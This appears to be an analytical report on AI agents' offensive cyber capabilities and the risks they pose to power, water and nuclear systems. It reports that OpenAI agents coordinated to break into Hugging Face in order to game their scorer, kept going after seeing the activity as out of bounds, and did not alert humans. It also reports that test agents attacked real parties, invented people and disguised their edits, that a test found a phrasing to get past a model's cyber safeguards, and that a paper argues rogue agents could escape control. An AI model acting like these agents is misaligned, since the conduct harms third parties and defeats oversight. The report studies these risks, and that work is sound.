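About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack quickly, although some may have contributed only briefly.

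That figure shows that, among agents that had already started to break the rules, very few stopped when the target changed from a test to another company. It does not mean that 90% of any group of agents would join an attack. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, and most had found it because they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI calculated that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. Agents that had enough time and a solvable task mostly had no reason to look for a way to cheat.

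The attack declined as quickly as it had grown. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know which. By then, interest was also falling because the agents had found little about the scorer.

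The remaining agents kept going without the coordinators. On 13 July, they modified one of Hugging Face's private repositories and again took administrator control of OpenAI's package store. Hugging Face locked them out the same day.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the agents had lost access, and told Hugging Face.

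### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list every reason each agent gave for joining. Most gave several.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
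| To obtain credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The same system classified about 60 agents as acting mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 as acting mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

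OpenAI describes a different motive, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's technical analysis, likewise wrote that the agents were looking for answers in the company's datasets. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the transcripts better, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. The difference matters in practice because an agent that is only looking for an answer can stop once it finds one, while an agent trying to control how it is judged has a reason to keep acquiring access.

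Agents usually shared what they found, even when this didn't help with their own tasks. They wrote about helping "peers" and "the collective". Wijk and colleagues found a few cases in which one agent explicitly offered a favour in return for another, but saw no free-riding. One likely reason for the sharing is that the agents were trained in teamwork. Agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions, which would make the attack partly a case of instructions spreading from agent to agent.

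Few of the agents can have misunderstood the situation. In the samples that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it could reach through a hacked system. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the way into the company's servers vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent obeyed.

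The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some saw no way to reach a human, and others thought it wasn't their job. This is a problem for any safety plan that relies on agents to report each other, at least when the agents are copies of the same model.

### How well the group worked

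The group did not achieve its goal. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way to get past the scorer they imagined. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That may be true of the steps of the break-in, but evidence from Wijk and colleagues contradicts it for the effort as a whole. They add that it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

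Some of the agents' coordination clearly failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, too little time for anyone to answer. Another found that someone had overwritten its files although it had asked everyone to leave them alone. Several agents persuaded others to change their plans by confidently predicting when their computing environments would restart, but the predictions were wrong.

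About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. Most or all of the others ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual cyber safeguards. Wijk and colleagues were surprised by how easily agents understood notes that seemed to lack essential context. They suggest that copies of the same or similar models already share that context.

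Another weakness of the evidence, new to this kind of investigation, is that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, because there was far too much material for three people to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, so they may have made the attackers look better coordinated, or better intentioned, than they were. The investigators saw no specific sign that the analysis was deliberately misleading, but they could not rule it out.

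OpenAI chose what data to provide and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note saying so. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that their data covered just over 90% of the relevant activity. The report's broad outline of the attack is therefore much more reliable than its accounts of individual events.

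The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data, and at least one of them avoided rebooting or deleting the company's machines on ethical grounds. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse, and nobody has shown what they would have done if the information they wanted had been on the network of a hospital or a power company.

### Warning or laboratory accident

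Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, regards the attack as a major warning. OpenAI calls it the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation, and says organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction. It expects criminals and other attackers to start using such groups deliberately soon.

Others put more weight on OpenAI's failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed or did not act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, similarly points to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this reading, OpenAI gave impossible tasks to unusually persistent hacking agents,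 removed their safeguards, connected them all to one vulnerable service and then failed to respond to the warning signs.

OpenAI partly agrees. It calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments, agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. It also says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests of its own remedies after it knew what to look for.

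Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do. His account is reassuring about the agents' aims, but they still intruded into Hugging Face's production systems.

The agents could get out because of the security failures, and so many of them tried because their tasks were impossible. This does not explain why agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds continued with it. The conditions were also less unusual than the word "outlier" suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult, at the scale of its training, to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way. Companies that run thousands of agents will keep accidentally giving some of them broken tasks and shared tools.

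The attack is therefore strong evidence for one link in the chain, that one developer's agents can start working together without being told to. It is moderate evidence for the next link, because the agents got into a real company's production systems, though they began with credentials that users had left publicly accessible. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to cause a catastrophe.

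### Agents from different developers

Neither attack is known to have involved cooperation between agents from different developers. Anthropic describes only instances of Claude, and both models in the Hugging Face attack belonged to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have reportedly used improvised message boards too, but describe no messages between different companies' agents.

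However, agents can benefit from each other's work without any contact. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. During the attack, agents had also put files and stolen data on public services outside OpenAI. Another company's agents could in principle find such material and use it for their own purposes.

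## From breached networks to failed power and water systems

To cut off a city's electricity or water, a group of agents would have to break into both the utility's office network, which resembles any other company's, and its operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. Researchers have measured AI agents' skill at attacking office networks far more thoroughly than their skill at attacking OT.

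### Skill on simulated networks

The most detailed measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack instead of solving a single puzzle. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which the agent attacks a company network in 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

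AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both models got stuck on the ordinary computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so their failures are little evidence of how well they could attack the equipment itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

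Both networks were easy targets because they were small and undefended, the agent started with access to them, and it faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research and has three separately administered networks, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for intruders on individual machines. The earlier ranges contained a chain of weaknesses for the agent to find, but AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research network.

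In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved this cyber range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

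Zero Energy was still easier than AISI intended. A configuration error let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no security team, human or automated, to respond when the protective software detected something.

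The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets and better supporting software could improve them. That reasonably describes the models' skill, but not their chances against a defended organisation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

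AI systems' ability to avoid detection may be improving more slowly than their ability to break in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found that Astra averaged 100% success on individual tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues, partly for this reason, that tests should include active defenders. Until tests include them, the published success rates apply best to organisations where nobody is monitoring the network.

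AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, while the public versions refuse many such requests. But The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to find a way of phrasing requests that got past all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, though AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a more lasting problem because no company can enforce safeguards on them. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that they lag the best models by four to six months, and he expects some to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. That forecast is uncertain, since AISI cautioned in an earlier analysis that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

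### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and in September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model reaches this level if it can, on its own, find zero-days across hardened systems and develop working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level objective.

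OpenAI gave its own model this designation, and Irregular's evaluation only partly supports it. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Zero Energy later provided better evidence for the second criterion, because the agents received an objective and had to find their own way through a hardened network. However, AISI had mistakenly given them a head start. Neither criterion requires a model to damage physical equipment, so a Critical rating isn't evidence that Astra could cause a blackout.

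### Agents that acted on real systems without permission

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 incident during a test in which agents had to solve a cyber range. The agents were connected to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

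The most serious incident was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victims will later install. An agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious programs by sending them messages and files.

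AISI found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering what had happened. But it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on a person's vigilance.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. As with the message board in the Hugging Face attack, nobody had asked for this coordination, though it was on a much smaller scale. RAND's researchers separately saw one AI model save time and money by exploiting the progress a different model had made in a system.

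The programmer Simon Willison was unimpressed by AISI's precautions. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, since they had open internet access and the filters were disabled. In some runs, the agent also believed, because of a faulty prompt, that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks to attack and listed several systems as out of scope, though AISI acknowledges that it never specifically told the agents not to act against other systems on the internet. AISI has since restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

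Anadolu Agency (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured Anthropic evaluations, and that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

Evidence conflicts on whether newer models behave better. OpenAI says that Astra stays within the limits of its authority better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Socket points to outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in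 29.2% of AISI's runs, against 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had requested the attacks, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better in ordinary programming and also be more likely to complete an attack when a hard hacking task gives it a reason to break the rules, partly because it is more capable.

### Why a breached office is not a blackout

An intruder who controls every computer in a power company's offices can steal its records and stop it from sending bills, but must overcome four more obstacles to cut off the electricity.

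The first is separation. Utilities keep OT on its own network, with few connections to the offices, and some equipment has no connections at all. Remote logins added by operators and suppliers have weakened this separation, but control systems are also layered internally. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes a February 2020 ransomware attack that spread from an American gas company's offices into its control network. It disabled the operators' screens but didn't touch the controllers, and the company never lost control of its equipment.

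Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to acquire. Controllers take numeric commands, and the same command may open a valve at one plant and do nothing at another. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも* reports on a briefing by the chief executive of Dragos, an industrial security firm. He said that until about 2021, infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each physically destructive attack separately. Even substations in Washington and Tokyo used different equipment and communication methods.

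Independent safety systems also limit the damage. A protective relay trips a breaker when it senses an electrical fault, and a mechanical valve releases excess pressure whatever the control software commands. If an attacker opens breakers, staff can end the outage by closing them. To destroy the equipment, the attacker usually has to defeat these safety systems as well.

Finally, people can often run a plant by hand. In 2023, attackers took over a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, through an internet connection protected by a default password. The operators disconnected the controller and ran the station manually. Hammer, drawing on official US records, writes that no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid, taken control of a gas pipeline or delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

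### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian grid

Three well-known attacks did get past these obstacles. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings, and outside experts estimate that it ruined about 1,000 of them. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its creators needed several zero-days and detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery. Stuxnet spread to many computers around the world but did almost no physical damage outside Natanz, because it looked for that one kind of installation.

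In December 2015, attackers whom Western governments link to Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had spent months inside the companies' networks, learning how the operators worked, and then opened the breakers through the operators' own control systems. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within a few hours.

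A year later, the attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using software that could communicate directly with grid equipment. Later analysis suggested that they had also tried to disable protective relays, which might have caused lasting damage when staff restored the power, but an error made the attempt fail.

These attacks show that skilled teams with state backing can overcome the obstacles, though the work took them months or longer. The Ukrainian attacks caused outages that lasted hours, and even Stuxnet only delayed the Iranian programme.

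### AI agents and industrial equipment

AI could make attacks on industrial control systems easier by supplying the specialist knowledge they require. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, ran the most direct test of this in a model factory it built in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight attack goals. One run went from the network's outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

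The models received only the boundaries of the network and no engineering documents, but they worked out what many of the devices did. One identified a protective relay as critical to safety and found a possible way to interfere with it. Another found that a single computer had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The model recognised that it could command the controllers while showing the operators false readings, as Stuxnet did.

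Some defences held for a time. One controller rejected a command to stop, and a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another route, but they relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal commands, which a better-run plant would restrict. The rules also required a person to approve any physical action. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, and moving a robotic arm doesn't show that a model could destroy a turbine. The result is still good evidence that lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle than it was.

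Frenos, another security firm, tested whether ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%, so AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by a few months may be too low for industrial attacks. Frenos gave the models information about their targets. The plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, and a plan that looks workable may still fail at a real plant.

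The best-documented intrusion at a utility took place in Mexico. According to Dragos, an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In January the attacker entered a water utility's office network. Claude surveyed the network, found a device connected to the water controls, and identified its password-protected login screen as a possible way in. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. It concluded that the AI had reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but had not invented any new method of attack.

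Other attacks have done physical damage. In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. In August, TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* reported that AI-written malware was hitting American energy, water and agricultural companies. Both reports could be true, since criminals may use AI to write malware that never damages a plant.

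Iran-linked hackers may have come closest to using AI in a cyberattack that caused physical damage. In October 2026, an attack on refrigeration systems hit more than 700 businesses in France, spoiled food and caused fires, according to ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*. Investigators found possible connections between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, but no proof that the hackers had used the model in the attack. In an experiment by the Israeli firm Claroty, AI took 28 minutes to reproduce about six months of research on industrial refrigeration. Repeating research is easier than doing it first, but an attacker may only need to repeat it.

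### Could a military AI agent spread and persist?

The attacks so far have depended on people who could stop them. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction, and could then lose control of them. They use "catastrophe" for an event with enormous losses, and place the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 at the lower end of the scale. Their argument has four main steps:

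1. AI tools can already perform almost every stage of a cyberattack, so a fully autonomous agent is mainly a matter of combining them.
2. States have strong reasons to build such agents, aim them at power, water and fuel systems, and put them into service before testing them thoroughly.
3. An agent that escaped control could copy itself to computers around the world or divide itself among them, and defenders would have to find every part.
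4. Such an agent could therefore cause a catastrophe, even without superhuman intelligence.

The case for the first step has become stronger since the paper was written. The paper divided an attack into seven stages and found evidence of AI performing each of them except the last, in which the attacker decides how to use the access and acts. It predicted that developers would combine separate modules for research, programming and planning. On the Zero Energy cyber range, one general model did all of this work without help. But the exercise ended when the agent gained control of the research network, so it tested little of the last stage, in which an attacker would have to damage a power station.

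Good evidence supports part of the second step. Hammer cites a warning by American agencies that Chinese state hackers had been inside US infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Dubber and Lazar say a small state might want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed or cut off its leaders. They give no example of a state building one and acknowledge that there is no public evidence of a deployed MAICA. States also have a reason to keep control, because a threat against a power grid works as blackmail only if the attacker can call off the attack once the victim gives in.

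The third step is the weakest. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes of data that went unnoticed for too long, and infer that an AI model could copy itself unnoticed too. But copying a model is easier than running it. A large model needs expensive processors for as long as it runs, and their owners may notice the unauthorized use. Splitting the model across distant machines also slows it down, because the pieces have to keep exchanging data. Dubber and Lazar admit these difficulties but regard them as engineering problems that well-funded states could solve in a few years. They may be right, particularly if smaller models become capable enough. An agent could instead rent computing power or use a company's model through a stolen account, but the provider could then shut it off.

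They also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for the real world. They argue that computer networks use well-specified protocols, so an agent doesn't face the ambiguity that confuses a robot on a battlefield. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, though neither could adapt. This is a good answer for office networks, but in a plant, an agent may be able to read exactly which number a message changes without learning what that number does to the water. The two worms also did most of their damage to ordinary computers, and the damage was far below the scale of the tsunami.

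The fourth step therefore doesn't follow from the first three. An agent could survive on thousands of computers for years and still be unable to cause more than brief local outages. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to get past the obstacles at many plants and keep those plants out of action for a long time.

### Many plants at once

A simultaneous attack could do more harm than the same number of attacks spread over a year. Utilities generally plan to keep the power on if any single major component fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a region has ten important substations, that it can manage without any one of them, and that an attack on each has a 20% chance of success. If the attacks come one at a time and engineers repair each substation before the next attack, the region never loses two together. If all ten come at once and succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing at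 least two is

1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 ≈ 62%

If all ten substations use the same equipment from one supplier, with the same flaw, the attack may work at all of them or none. The chance of losing at least two then falls to 20%, but the chance of losing all ten also becomes 20%, up from about one in ten million. Attackers have already exploited such uniformity. Those who breached the Aliquippa controller compromised at least 75 controllers of the same make in the United States, including 34 at water and wastewater systems.

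Failures can also spread to equipment that nobody attacked. In a cascading failure, one power line shuts down and its current shifts to other lines, which may then overload and shut down too. In August 2003, a few power lines in Ohio failed after touching trees, while a software fault kept the control room's alarms silent. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and some areas waited days for power. This accident shows how a small local failure can spread when operators don't know about it. Water pumps and telephone networks also need electricity, and a long blackout makes repairs harder because crews need telephones.

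The number of crews also limits how quickly a utility can recover. If a utility has ten crews and each needs three hours to restore a substation by hand, it can restore 30 substations in nine hours, but 300 would take almost four days. The Ukrainian companies recovered quickly in 2015 partly because their equipment was intact. Large transformers are often built to order and can take more than a year to replace, so an attack that destroyed many of them would leave utilities short of spares as well as crews.

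A group of AI agents is well suited to the preparation, because each instance can study a different plant while a coordinator sets the time of the attack. A hundred runs would cost only about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy. But waiting for the right moment risks discovery. If an attacker has entered 50 utilities and each has an independent 5% chance of discovering it before the attack begins, the chance that none does is only about 8%. Once one utility raises the alarm, the others can look for the same signs of intrusion.

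### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages because they own the systems, can read the source code and can test for weaknesses every day. AISI used several models to test its own live systems. The models found critical flaws that nobody had noticed, and AISI's engineers fixed them. A series of British government exercises found 407 security problems in public government code, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*.

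Flaws have to be fixed as well as found, and fixing them is slow in power and water systems. Haigh wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, but a utility may have to shut down part of a plant to update a controller, and some controllers are so old that their makers no longer issue updates. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. Hammer reports that over 70% of the systems the Environmental Protection Agency inspected between September 2023 and May 2024 were violating basic federal security requirements. Some had never changed their default passwords, a problem that can be found and fixed without AI.

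Dubber and Lazar recommend defences that would work even against an undetected attacker. Utilities should divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the next, keep paper copies of critical records, and make sure that staff can run the equipment locally when the computers fail. This advice is sound whether or not the rogue agent they describe ever appears, but following it costs money because utilities need enough staff who know how to run the equipment by hand. Hammer points out that remote control has allowed a crew of two to run a plant that used to need six.

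## Taking control of nuclear launch systems

The US nuclear launch system relies on people, and on codes locked in safes, to stop a false order before any missile leaves its silo, whereas a well-prepared power company keeps staff who can close a breaker by hand to recover after an attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces an order from the president to the crews who carry it out. It draws on official documents and interviews with former officials, but some details about the codes come from press accounts.

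### From the president to the launch crew

An officer follows the president everywhere with a briefcase that holds the prepared strike options and secure communications equipment. To give the order, the president reads a code from a plastic card, known as the "biscuit", to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The code proves the president's identity but can't unlock or fire anything. An impostor would need the current code, access to a secure line and a voice that convinces the officers listening. AI can imitate a voice, which is probably the easiest of the three to get.

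The impostor would also need a believable reason for calling. Robert Kehler, a retired general who commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called him unexpectedly, he would first have asked his own operations centre what was going on. The Congressional Research Service (2024) adds that the defence secretary, or an officer at the command centre, could confirm that the order came from the president. These checks are weakest when the warning system already reports an attack, because the president may then have less than ten minutes to decide, and nobody would be surprised by a presidential call about nuclear weapons.

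The command center next turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. An attacker who bypassed the president would have to forge this message. Breaking into the network that carries it wouldn't be enough, because an intruder without the codes could send only an invalid order.

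When the message arrives, the crews open a locked safe and compare the message's codes with those on a sealed card inside. An attacker can't read or alter that card over a network. Minuteman missiles are the land-based part of the US force, and five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50. Each crew enters the strike plan and the unlock codes, and its two officers turn their keys at the same moment. This counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the firing key, and a launch reportedly takes four people.

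The crews offer little protection against a forged message with the right codes. They cannot know why an order was given, and they are trained to presume that it is lawful. Under the voting rule, two crews can fire the missiles even if the other three refuse. An attacker with genuine codes would therefore defeat several safeguards at once, so security depends more on keeping the codes secret than on the number of people involved.

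Knight-Boyle judges the chance of a launch without a presidential order to be extremely low. Most American critics of the system worry instead that a president could order an unwise first strike. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, proposals for reform now focus on that risk rather than on an unauthorised launch.

AI agents have shown skills, such as finding software flaws and exposed passwords, that could help an attacker break into the computers of contractors and offices around the launch system. A group of agents could search many of these computers at once. But the group would still need the codes, and adding agents doesn't make a secret code easier to guess if the system rejects wrong ones.

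### Blocking a launch is a different problem

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes two functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): positive control, which ensures that weapons fire when the proper authority orders it, and negative control, which ensures that they don't fire otherwise. To cause a launch, an attacker has to defeat negative control by satisfying every check. Blocking a launch means defeating positive control, which requires no codes because a broken communications link stops genuine orders.

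The United States has spare routes for sending launch orders in case an attacker blocks the main ones. If an attack destroys the Pentagon's command center, a specially equipped aircraft can take over. Another aircraft, the E-6B, can send orders to submarines and bombers, and can launch Minuteman missiles itself if their crews' bunkers are disabled. To stop the whole force from launching, an attacker would have to cut all of these routes at about the same time. However, the spare routes make negative control harder, because each is another source of orders that the military must protect against impostors.

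A single fault can cut launch crews off from many nuclear weapons. On 23 October 2010, crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, about a ninth of the total, for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the failure to a badly seated circuit card, found no evidence of an attack, and said it could still have launched the missiles from the air.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who campaigned against keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, drew a more worrying conclusion in the New York Times in 2017, writing that the crews could not have told whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles during the outage. According to Blair, President Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses, and investigators found that hackers might have been able to shut down Minuteman guidance systems through internet connections. Such an attack would have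 put the missiles out of service for days or weeks but would not have launched them.

Blair also described a flaw from the 1990s that comes closer to a takeover of launch systems. It might have let hackers control a Navy radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. The Navy responded by telling crews not to act on an unexpected order until a second source had confirmed it. Blair learned of this from military officials, and outsiders can't check the details. Even with control of the transmitter, the hackers would have needed valid codes.

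States have a motive to block a rival's launch, because doing so would make their own first strike safer. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a series of war games in which officers, officials and academics managed a nuclear crisis. Many players who could exploit a flaw in their opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21% of the groups with such an advantage went on to launch a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, so these percentages are weak evidence of how real leaders would act, but the result is a reason to take attacks that block a launch as seriously as attacks that cause one.

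### Reviews of cyber risk, and new digital links

Official reviews have found security gaps but no way to launch a missile. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the military had not tested most of its nuclear systems from end to end against a highly skilled cyberattack. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that tests of weapons under development had found serious flaws in nearly all of them. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. The auditors didn't name the weapons, so the public can't tell whether any of them were nuclear.

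The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, published a study of four scenarios in the same year: false warnings, disrupted communications, malicious code that enters a weapon through a supplier, and thieves who use a cyberattack to get past the physical security around a weapon. None of them involves a hacker firing a missile remotely. These reviews are several years old and predate capable AI agents. More recent assessments probably exist but are secret.

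Knight-Boyle writes that the older parts of NC3 were largely invulnerable to cyberattack because they had no internet connection, and that modernisation will make the system more vulnerable. If Blair's account is right, the older parts were less secure than Knight-Boyle suggests. Wehsener and colleagues also point out that Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no outside connection, and that an intruder can get in through contractors. They agree that modernisation will make NC3 more vulnerable, because many older American systems are analogue and their replacements will depend on software. They recommend that NC3 operators assume an intruder is already inside the system.

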